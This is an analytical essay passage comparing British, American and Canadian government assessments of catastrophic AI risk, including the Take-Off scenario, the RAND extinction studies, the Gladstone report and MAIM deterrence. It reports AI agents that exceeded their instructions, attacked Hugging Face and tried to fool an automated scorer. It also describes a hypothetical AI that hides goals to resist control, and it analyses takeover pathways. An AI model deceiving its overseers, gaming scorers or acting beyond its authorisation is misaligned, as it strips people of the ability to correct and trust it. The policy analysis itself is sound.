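Another part of the British government, the Government Office for Science, has already described an extreme case in *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, a month before the latest register. The Office advises ministers on science, and it worked with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The document contains five scenarios that officials in any department can use to test their plans.

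| Scenario | AI compared with people by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, little economic benefit, and most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Wide adoption, considerable job losses, and many harms that security measures struggle to contain |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most work and systems mostly secure |
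| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with most of the profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Rapid growth, an arms race, and systems with hidden goals |

The Office first developed the scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five questions about AI that were both important and very uncertain, such as how capable it would become and how far countries would cooperate. It defined two extreme answers to each question, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the Office added a sixth question, about job losses.

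In Take-Off, AI research becomes automated, and from 2029 the leading systems surpass human experts at almost everything. A partnership between the American government and American companies controls the best systems, with China close behind. The operators of the leading system don't notice that it acquired goals during training that lead it to resist human control. Because of the race, they dismiss warnings and give it power over critical systems. It hides its aims by making incidents look isolated and repairs look successful.

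The outlook to 2040 describes the gravest consequences. To keep or extend their own power, AI systems might use cyber attacks or dangerous scientific knowledge, disrupt critical infrastructure, or persuade powerful people. In the most extreme case, the Government Office for Science writes, "this could pose an existential threat". The Office does not specify in that passage whether the threat is to the United Kingdom or to humanity.

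Take-Off also describes a danger to national independence that could arise even if AI remains under human control. In it, middle powers, including the UK, have lost much of their influence because they cannot compete. A small lead in AI could leave a rival country blind and defenceless against cyber attack. The Office does not describe a state being conquered, but a country in that position might have to accept another government's terms.

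Take-Off also shows how much the register's assessment periods matter. The arrival of these systems in 2029 falls within the five-year period starting in July 2026 but outside the two-year period. Much of the time in which the most serious harms might occur, up to 2040, falls outside both.

The government has expressed more concern over time. In an earlier paper on its first scenarios, the UK government found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but added that many experts considered one highly unlikely. Such a threat would require systems that could outpace efforts to contain them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. In its main findings for 2026, the Office writes that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", and does not repeat the experts' view.

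The document is not an official judgement that AI threatens the British state, and every page carries a notice that it is not government policy. The Office left out anything the UK might do to prevent these outcomes so that departments could test their own policies against them. It also gave no likelihood for any scenario, reasoning that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep.

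Refusing to invent a number is honest, but it means ministers cannot place Take-Off on the matrix, as they can a pandemic or a flood, and compare it with other risks. A Treasury official deciding between flood defences and preparations for a loss of control would have a score for flooding but only a written scenario for loss of control, and would probably choose the flood defences, whatever the merits of the case.

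### Testing whether the government could respond

The National Capabilities Assessment avoids part of this problem by examining how well the government could respond to an emergency. In 2026 officials reviewed 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team supported by the Government Office for Science challenged the results (known as red-teaming). The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the "systemic findings", but the assessment is internal and the public does not know what they were.

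This kind of test can be useful even when nobody can estimate a probability. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether it would have the legal power to shut the computers down. Mengesha and colleagues recommend planning around such capabilities to remedy the register's weaknesses.

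The current assessment probably cannot provide those answers, because officials measure preparedness against reasonable worst-case scenarios. If no scenario involves a loss of control over AI, they have no reason to test whether they could regain it. They may still test how well prepared they are for many of the consequences. For example, a national power cut requires the same backup generators whether a storm or an AI system caused it. Planning for common consequences is the government's best defence against dangers it has not foreseen.

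That defence is limited when the cause can adapt, as the July agents did. A more capable group might damage the power grid again while engineers were restoring it. Generators would give the government time, but it would also need a way to stop the agents.

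## RAND's two studies of catastrophic and extinction risk

In 2022, the United States Congress ordered an assessment of dangers that could set back civilisation or wipe out humanity. It was to include very unlikely dangers, whereas British officials discount highly unlikely versions of a danger before they score it. RAND carried out the assessment and published it in 2024. A year later, RAND researchers asked whether AI in particular could kill everyone.

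### What the 2022 Act required

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the American response to disasters, to assess global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. They had to estimate likelihood and consequences wherever feasible and credible. They also had to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to the government's emergency plans, and FEMA had to lead a national exercise to test it.

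The Act defines an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide. An earlier Senate bill also included events that would "destroy" civilisation, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), but the final definition omits them.

Neither definition covers the end of a single state. The Act's definition of a "catastrophic incident" comes closer, because it includes disasters that severely disrupt government functions in one area. However, Congress used that term mainly for the emergency plans, and the assessment focuses on global harm.

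*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) combines the Act's definitions with other measures, including a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage from a paper for the United Nations. About half of the world's states have fewer than 10 million people, so any of them could lose its entire population without meeting the death threshold.

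### Six dangers compared

The assessment covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Henry Willis, the lead author, and his team reviewed unclassified research on each danger and traced how it might lead to disaster. The Department of Homeland Security paid for the work, but the conclusions are not official policy.

The team considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, including people's health and control over their surroundings. A danger that killed relatively few people but brought down governments could therefore count as a catastrophe. This makes the method better suited to questions about a state's governing order than the British register, which has no such category.

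| Danger | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Expected risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | City-sized devastation about every 100 years, country-sized every 100,000, global every 10 million | Strong, from geology and astronomy | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Good on regional effects, weaker on timing and global effects | Constant |
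| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; more than 4°C less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Good for natural outbreaks, poor for accidents and engineered diseases | Rising |
| AI | No figure | Little evidence and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |

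The figures for natural hazards are good enough to compare with the history of state death. Other states have been a far greater danger to a state's survival than asteroids or volcanoes. An asteroid large enough to devastate a country has about a 0.001 per cent chance of hitting the Earth each year, and most such asteroids would land in the sea or on another country. Before 1945, the average state's yearly chance of disappearing was around 500 times higher. The chance of a supereruption anywhere in the next 30 years is about 0.2 per cent.

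Estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance of a large nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, or around 54 per cent by 2100. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8 per cent and of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55 per cent. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, put them at 4 per cent and 0.074 per cent. The specialists therefore thought a catastrophe was about 15 times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters 54 times. An assessor who counted only extinction would leave out nearly all the risk that either group estimated.

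Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying on probabilities. Several of the dangers are new or last occurred long ago, so there is too little evidence about them. The dangers also arise in such different ways that a single number for each would leave out more than it conveyed. Willis and colleagues doubted that asking experts would solve the problem for something as new as AI, and they treated surveys of AI researchers as informed opinion.

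They instead rated their confidence in what people know about each stage of a disaster. They had high confidence that humanity could recover from events short of a catastrophe and that extinction would be permanent. Their confidence about recovery from a catastrophe was medium because history provides some examples. It was low for everything else, including whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. Low confidence means only that current understanding could easily turn out to be wrong, not that an outcome is improbable.

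The study is inconsistent about how the risk from AI will change. A table marks it as increasing over the next decade, but the text describes the change as too uncertain to determine with any confidence. The text's assessment fits the evidence better, because the team expected AI to become more capable and more widely used but could not predict how far safety measures would keep up.

### How AI multiplies other dangers

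Willis and colleagues describe AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse because, unlike an asteroid, it has no physical effect of its own. They say it adds "entropy and chaos" to problems that people already struggle to manage, by giving more people the means to cause harm and introducing new errors into systems that were already hard to control. AI can also reduce some dangers, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines or track asteroids.

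This can happen through deliberate misuse or through failure, when AI influences an important system in a way that nobody wanted. A common cause of failure is a specification failure, in which people give the AI a goal that only approximates what they want. In a 2017 experiment, for example, researchers rewarded a simulated robot hand when a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a successful grab. Other systems fail because the world differs from their training data. The team adds that errors can be hard to find and that retraining may hide a fault without removing it.

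Nuclear war is the best-developed example. An AI system might launch a weapon without any human deciding to, but the team considers this the least likely case. It is much more likely that leaders would retaliate after a faulty system falsely indicated an attack. A government might also start a war because it trusted AI to find and destroy all of its enemy's weapons first. Even AI with no connection to nuclear weapons could raise the risk by making military deception easier and so destroying trust between rivals. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, similarly identify six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely.

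A small increase in a yearly risk can add up to a large one over decades. Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year implies a 26 per cent chance of a large nuclear war over 30 years. If AI doubled the yearly figure, an assumption made here only for illustration, the chance would rise to about 45 per cent. Many states might not survive that war, even though AI had only made an existing danger worse. An assessor who recorded the whole increase under nuclear war might still conclude that AI was a minor risk.

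The worry about pandemics is that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen or find information that used to require specialist training. Willis and colleagues emphasise that an attacker who knew how to make a weapon would still need laboratory skills, materials and equipment to make it.

The argument about the environment is less convincing. An AI system told to maximise farm output might encourage people to clear forests if its goal didn't include the value of forests. People already clear forests without AI, and the team thinks AI is about as likely as people to cause a global environmental catastrophe. The team also warns about energy use, citing an estimate that training one model produced about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. That is roughly what 55 people produce in a year, so even a thousand such models would add little to global emissions.

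AI could also disrupt finance, government and essential services. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day, and software with more control over more markets could do far greater damage. Attackers might corrupt the AI systems that operate or protect a power grid, and AI propaganda could divide a population. According to the study, whether such disruption became a global catastrophe would depend more on how weak and interconnected the affected systems were than on any revolutionary ability of the AI. That suggests a national assessor should start by asking which of the country's own systems could fail together.

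The idea that AI multiplies existing dangers does not fit human disempowerment, in which AI systems take over decisions and people cannot take them back, because there is no existing danger for AI to make worse. Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that disempowerment could happen within 30 years, called its likelihood over a century unknowable, and described the scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". They also asked what a very capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe.

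The question is a good one, but the team's answer is firmer than its evidence allows. The team had just explained that the risk was deeply uncertain and that hardly any rigorous models of it existed. With so little research, a literature review would probably have found no compelling evidence of the danger, whether or not it was real.

### What the 2024 study could not include

All of these findings predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. The most recent models the study names are from the same generation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The study describes existing AI as narrow, meaning useful in only one area of thought at a time. That description was already debatable for chatbots, and it does not fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

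Later events support the section on specification failures. The July agents tried to fool an automated scorer, which was a much more serious version of the robot hand's trick. OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, which supports the warning that errors can be hard to detect.

The dismissal of disempowerment is now less convincing. In the July attack, AI agents knowingly exceeded their instructions, so the early part of such a scenario is now an empirical question. The later part, in which people permanently lose control of something they need to survive, remains hypothetical.

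The study's advice on emergencies also looks dated. The team listed ways to prevent each danger, limit the damage and recover, but considered response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because the possible pathways to disaster were too uncertain. Hugging Face, however, locked out the remaining agents without knowing whose they were. A government could likewise decide who can disconnect a data centre without knowing how an AI disaster began.

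### The search for a path to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND published in May 2025, examines what an AI would have to do to cause human extinction. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove that hypothesis wrong. Vermeer explained in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, that they started from this position because people are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet.

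RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate to cause harm). In each scenario, they assumed AI could contribute, then asked whether anyone would survive.

Both RAND studies found that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter, with widespread famine, but some people would probably survive. The 2024 study's finding covers existing and foreseeable arsenals.

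Vermeer and his colleagues were more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, many of them probably in remote places, so an AI would also have to find and kill the survivors. They thought this would be extremely difficult but could not rule it out. One difficulty is that robots would need much more development before they could do this without human help.

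RAND's researchers called malicious geoengineering a "true extinction threat", as quoted by the technology news site The Sociable, because extreme enough climate change could leave people nowhere to live. It was unclear, though, what AI would contribute. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* instead lists climate change among the unlikely routes to extinction. The two accounts are compatible if ConsumerAffairs means the warming people are already causing, rather than a deliberate attempt to make the climate as deadly as possible.

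The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) also quotes the study's overall finding that extinction is not plausible unless somebody intends it. According to Vermeer and his colleagues, an AI would need all of the following to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
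- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had gone

The July agents had no goal of hurting anyone and could not run without OpenAI's machines, so by this standard they were far from being an extinction threat.

### Whether the method works

Requiring a describable path helps guard against vague alarm, because anyone who claims that AI will kill everyone has to say what would kill them and how the last survivors would die. If the claim depends on a robot that does not exist, other people can check whether anyone is close to building it. Governments can also use the list of requirements to decide what to monitor. For example, evidence that AI systems could maintain their own power supply would be more worrying than another high exam score.

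One convincing scenario would have disproved the starting hypothesis, but failing to find one proves very little, because a few researchers could have missed a path that exists. Vermeer and his colleagues considered three scenarios and didn't claim to have covered every possibility.

Some people reply that an AI much more intelligent than its human opponents would find a path they could not foresee. A beginner playing a chess champion can be confident of losing without knowing which moves the champion will make. The comparison is only partly persuasive, because the beginner's confidence rests on the champion's record of beating beginners under fixed rules, and no AI has a comparable record against humanity. But it shows that a prediction can be reasonable even if nobody can describe each step, as long as other evidence supports it.

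Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects to testing one method of killing at a time. The Observatory, which works to reduce such risks, argues that an AI that had taken control could combine methods or order some people to kill others, and could take as long as it liked because it might stay in control for billions of years. The objection is strong against arguments that depend on survivors hiding from a single disaster. But it assumes that the AI has already gained permanent control, which is the most disputed step, and RAND's study covered only what could happen with particular weapons.

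An AI that controlled a country's nuclear weapons and factories, and could make its officials do what it wanted, would already have ended that country's governing order, whether or not it killed anybody. Meeting three of the study's four requirements for extinction, all except the objective of killing everyone, might therefore be enough to end a state.

The claim that extinction requires intent is also open to question. People have driven many species extinct without wanting to, usually by hunting them or taking over their habitat. An AI pursuing some other goal might harm people in the same way. In the study's favour, people are much better than most animals at noticing a threat, moving and fighting back, so an accident would have to be unusually thorough to kill everyone, though it would take less to bring down a government.

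A slow decline is another path outside the three scenarios. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a contributor argues that people could gradually lose power as AI systems surpass them, and eventually go extinct. The 2024 study allows for slow harm of this kind, such as AI spreading through critical infrastructure until civilisation fails. A study organised around weapons is likely to miss this path because it may not involve an attack.

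The biggest problem with using the study for a national assessment is its high threshold, human extinction. If a disaster killed nine people in ten everywhere, about 800 million would survive, roughly as many as lived in the middle of the eighteenth century. Humanity would not be extinct, but few governments could collect taxes, run hospitals or defend a border after losing 90 per cent of their people, and many states would probably disappear. The worst pandemic in the British register kills about one person in 80. Most disasters that could end a state fall between that pandemic and extinction in severity, and neither method describes them well.

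ConsumerAffairs reports that Vermeer opposes shutting down AI research but still considers stronger safety measures and planning essential. The 2024 team concentrated on the direct effects of each danger and acknowledged that indirect effects also deserved attention. This focus is a serious limitation for AI, because most of the harm the team described would be indirect.

### Frequent accidents and national resilience

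RAND's more recent work has turned to less extreme disasters. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, starts from the idea that AI accidents will become a normal part of life. He takes this from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some technologies are so complicated, and their parts so closely connected, that accidents are inevitable. Small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the trouble spreads before operators understand it. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that were already this complicated and closely connected. In a 2026 survey of firms that use AI, only one in five had mature arrangements for supervising agents.

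Many of these accidents would be cheap and some might cost billions of dollars, but even the largest that Jackson has in mind would fall well short of a national catastrophe. He is concerned that, if there were enough of them, their combined cost could cancel out much or even all of the benefit a country gained from AI.

In an invented example, two countries each gain $100 billion a year from AI once they adopt it. The first adopts it at once but loses $60 billion a year to accidents and misuse. The second spends three years preparing carefully, then adopts it and loses only $20 billion a year. After six years both are $240 billion better off, but after ten years the second country has gained $560 billion and the first $400 billion. This is why Jackson regards resilience as a competitive advantage and not only as a safety measure. A country that loses the race to build the most advanced AI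 could still do better in the long run.

In the worst futures he considers, accidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains and labour markets, and the ability to recover could decide whether a government continues to function or even whether a nation survives. This bears much more directly on a state's survival than a search for human extinction does, although he gives no probability for such a future.

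His argument is limited because he assumes that the benefits of AI will be large and sets aside how they are divided within a country. A country might gain overall while most of its people were worse off, which could cause the unrest he lists among the possible harms. Even so, the paper largely reverses RAND's 2024 position that response and recovery did not seem to apply to AI at all.

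## Two reports that treat advanced AI as a threat to national survival

RAND struggled to find a complete way that AI could kill everyone. Two other American reports describe a much more serious threat. The consultancy Gladstone AI wrote the first for the State Department in 2024, drawing heavily on interviews with people who work on AI. The second, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is about power between countries. It argues that AI could end a state even if it always did what its owner wanted.

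### What the State Department paid for

In October 2022 a State Department bureau that deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers invited bids for a study of AI. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the study would help officials decide whether to add AI to the risks they monitor. Gladstone, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract and delivered a 247-page report in February 2024.

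News stories correctly described the result as a government-commissioned report, but that description was easy to misread. A notice on the first page says the report's views are not those of the State Department or the government. Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, reports that the department stressed the same point, and quotes no official who endorsed the findings. The department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to its list. RAND's 2024 assessment had a similar status.

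Gladstone recommended that Congress outlaw training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, and suggested that the limit might be just above what GPT-4 had needed. It also proposed a new agency to license less powerful models, and raised the possibility of making it a crime to publish the inner workings of powerful ones. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) measured safety by a "breakout timeline", the time somebody starting from scratch would need to match the best existing system. Its example rules aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4.

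### How interviews became an "extinction-level threat"

Over thirteen months, Harris and colleagues spoke to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, security experts and staff at leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, says in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the team included people who doubted the risks. The team also asked government experts on weapons of mass destruction to look for faults in its analysis.

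Gladstone reached its conclusion about extinction in several steps. The leading companies had said they expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 or sooner. Harris and colleagues define AGI as AI that can outperform people in every economically and strategically relevant field. Staff described competition that pushed safety and security aside, and nobody had a reliable method for controlling such a system. The last step was theoretical. VentureBeat quotes the report's argument that an AGI with the wrong goals is dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer". Gladstone expected such an AGI to seek power, as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts. If every attempt to contain it then failed, the worst outcome would be human extinction.

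Interviews are good evidence for the middle of this chain, because employees know whether their company is cutting corners. But employees have no special knowledge of how an unbuilt system would behave. Many of them have read the same papers and talked to each other, so 200 interviews are much weaker evidence than 200 independent observations.

The headlines also overstate Gladstone's claim, which is that the most advanced systems could, in the worst case, pose an extinction-level threat. Gladstone's definition of catastrophic risk covers a range of disasters, of which extinction is the most severe.

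Gladstone also asked experts at the leading companies for the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, though according to Egan, Gladstone warned in its report that they were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, but that is only weak evidence for the lower estimates. Someone who began the year thinking 4 and 20 per cent equally credible should have ended it about 55 per cent confident in the 4 per cent figure (0.96 / (0.96 + 0.80)).

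A less famous passage may matter more for the survival of a state. An employee at a well-known AI company told Gladstone that a forthcoming model might be persuasive enough to "break democracy" if somebody used it to manipulate voters. That would threaten a country's constitutional order even if nobody died, but the evidence for it was one employee's opinion of one model.

### What has happened to the two dangers since 2024

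Gladstone divided the danger into loss of control and weaponisation, in which people use AI to cause mass harm. Both dangers have become more concrete, though neither has come near the worst case.

Criminals have weaponised AI on a modest scale, as in the extortion campaign that Gabbard described to senators, but no known attack using AI has killed as many people as a weapon of mass destruction could. Gladstone also feared that foreign governments would steal American models. In June 2026, the CIA director accused rivals of attempting something similar.

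The evidence on loss of control has changed more. In 2024 it consisted mainly of theory and small experiments. The attack on Hugging Face then showed that agents could act against an outside company without anyone telling them to. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models in tests of hacking ability. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

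Harris and colleagues argued that competition gave companies little reason to spend time on safety, yet two of the fiercest competitors paused their own training. But they paused only after their models had acted without permission, whereas Gladstone's plan called for safeguards beforehand.

The US government did not adopt the limit on training, and companies have since built models far more capable than GPT-4. Greg Allen, a policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME in 2024 that such a ban was extremely unlikely without an outside shock. The July attack might have been that shock, but in October 2026 the head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force was still recommending that the United States stay ahead of its rivals.

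### Why a rival's obedient AI could be dangerous

Gladstone's worst case depends on people losing control of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* covers that possibility too, but its more distinctive claim is that success would also be dangerous. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers and the American military. Their argument has six steps:

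1. A state may become able to build superintelligence.
2. If that state kept control of it, it could turn its lead into an advantage that no rival could overcome.
3. Rivals could not safely rely on its restraint, since they would be unable to resist if its intentions changed.
4. If it lost control instead, the AI would endanger its rivals along with everyone else.
5. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect its owner to keep control.
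6. AI projects are fragile enough for a capable rival to sabotage.

The third step resembles the problem Fazal found with buffer states, where neither rival could trust the other's restraint. A government that feared a superintelligent rival would see the rival's capability as a threat even without evidence of hostility, because by the time hostile intent appeared it might be too late to respond.

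The second step is much more doubtful. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to end the Soviet Union's independence or even to stop it from building its own. By contrast, European empires used better weapons, ships and organisation to conquer much of Africa and Asia, which was possible because the gap was wide and lasted for decades. Whether superintelligence would be more like the early atomic bomb or the colonial gap depends on how quickly its owner could turn ideas into working factories and weapons, and on how soon others caught up.

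If the second step is right, the weaker state might not be invaded. Its government could receive an ultimatum it had no means of refusing and hand over control of its foreign policy, while its people went on living much as before. That would be state death by Fazal's definition, but not the extinction RAND looked for, because nobody would need to be killed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threatened states to respond with sabotage, from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. If every government expected sabotage, none would make an open bid for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that discouraged nuclear attacks in the Cold War. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate,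 and build data centres far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence has the attraction of slowing both sides down, when an ordinary race would speed them up.

Critics mostly doubt that MAIM would be as stable as MAD. The peace of the Cold War relied on an unmistakable trigger, since a government would know if a nuclear weapon had destroyed one of its cities. A central objection in Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that AI lacks an equally clear red line. A project might approach superintelligence through hundreds of small improvements, none of which looked like an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a related case from general deterrence theory, which requires a clear red line and a credible threat to respond when somebody crosses it. MIRI concludes that the proposal in its current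 form does not meet these conditions.

An invented example shows why the red line matters. Country A is building an advanced AI system. Country B's leaders believe that sabotage would certainly stop the project but would carry a 3 per cent chance of starting a war that ended B's independence. They should sabotage the project if they think it has more than a 3 per cent chance of ending B's independence. A's leaders would have to guess B's estimate of that chance. If they guess 1 per cent and B's estimate is actually 10 per cent, they will carry on and B will sabotage the project, although both governments reasoned sensibly.

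Security creates another difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that projects would need to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other private groups, but still vulnerable to surveillance and sabotage by foreign governments. This balance might not last, because developers have strong reasons to keep improving their defences. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

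In the example, suppose A is strengthening its defences, and that once it finishes, B could stop the project only with missiles. An attack would then carry a 15 per cent chance of a disastrous war, up from 3 per cent. Because B's leaders still put the danger from the project at 10 per cent, they would prefer to wait at that point. But they would rather attack now, while sabotage is still possible, so A's effort to protect itself could lead B to attack sooner.

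Governments might also be too slow to develop the necessary methods, or might be afraid to use them. This kind of attack has some precedent. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without starting a wider war, but Iraq went on to pursue nuclear weapons in secret. A state that lost a training run could likewise start again somewhere harder to find.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anybody recommends it, and that the practical task is to make their behaviour more predictable. The original proposal treats physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks.

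This reply is convincing on the likelihood of sabotage but less so on stability. With clear warnings, A would no longer have to guess where the red line is, but the warnings would do little about A's growing defences. None of the measures would help if a government mistook an accident for an attack. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A government that found its most important training run ruined might have much less time to decide whether a foreign rival was responsible.

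### A threat to one state and an advantage to another

Gladstone and *Superintelligence Strategy* can use the same words about national security and mean nearly opposite things.

| What happens | The state that built the AI | A rival state |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps control and uses the AI against the rival | Gains a decisive advantage | Could lose its independence |
| The owner keeps control but leaves the rival alone | Gains power and wealth | Survives, but depends on the owner's restraint |
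| The owner loses control | In danger | In danger |
| The rival sabotages the project | Loses the project and might retaliate | Keeps its independence unless war follows |

Gladstone mainly addresses the third row, where no state benefits and so every state has a reason to cooperate. In the first row, the event that ends one state is a victory for another, so whether AI is an existential threat depends on which state is being assessed.

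A reliable method of controlling advanced AI would also affect the two dangers differently. It would remove much of Gladstone's worst case, but it would make the AI more useful to its owner and therefore more frightening to a rival. A government that assessed only loss of control might see the method as good news and miss the new danger abroad.

The US intelligence agencies did not mention extinction in their 2026 assessment. They came closer to the second kind of reasoning when they warned that China aimed to lead in AI by 2030, but they wrote about a loss of advantage and did not suggest that China's lead would end the United States.

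### Canada's scenarios

Most governments are in country B's position but lack its ability to sabotage anything. Canada is one of the few to have considered this in some detail. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, warned in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) that unexpected leaps in AI could lead to "moments of strategic surprise". In March 2025 the office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials.

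In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. They chose five of the 30 resulting combinations to explore.

| Scenario for 2030 | Who controls the most advanced AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Many companies and countries | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
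| Precarious Precipice | Many companies and countries, at different speeds | Falling behind rivals, or handing too many decisions to AI |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states with ASI | War between them |
| Hyperpower | One company or state with ASI | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody | Disempowerment or extinction of humanity |

These scenarios include both American arguments. Rogue ASI is Gladstone's worst case, and Hyperpower is the monopoly that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that whoever controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence over any actor that does not", so their scenarios are not evidence that a monopoly would be that powerful. They also consider reliable human control of superintelligence highly unrealistic on a short timescale, but include it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

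The Canadian report also describes a danger missing from the table of owner and rival. In Hyperpower, a small faction inside the winning company or government might seize the AI and use it against its fellow citizens. The winning state would stay independent and dominate its rivals, but its constitutional order could end. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that even people in established democracies might be safer if several military powers shared control of such a system, because each could retaliate if another tried to take it over.

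Their advice on rivalry overlaps with that in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They propose considering agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. But they put more emphasis on international agreements, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Canada can argue for such agreements but has little power to enforce them.

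Network for Strategic Analysis' *Risks and Benefits of AI* (2026) argues that a country that will not build superintelligence has more reason to worry about those who do. Canada is unlikely to build it, but the report says that treating the subject as somebody else's problem for that reason "has the logic backwards". If the United States alone had superintelligence, Canada would face no obvious enemy, but its independence would depend on American goodwill much more than it does now.

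The Canadian scenarios, like the British ones for 2030, have no probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately selected extreme cases, and argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would justify preparing for it. That is a sound argument for making plans, but it does not establish that the chance is 5 per cent or how much a government should spend.

### The charge of threat inflation

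Critics accuse people who make such arguments of exaggerating the danger, sometimes for money. Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction to get regulators to burden their open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against the heads of rival companies. An extinction warning can also make jail terms for publishing software seem proportionate, a political effect of the kind that securitisation theory describes.

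Both reports also come from people with interests at stake. Gladstone sells briefings to the government, and its plan recommends heavy government spending on educating officials about AI. Mark Beall, one of the plan's three authors, left Gladstone to start a political fund that campaigned for AI safety laws. Wang's company worked for the American military, which might buy more AI if it feared a rival's AI. None of this shows that any of them was insincere.

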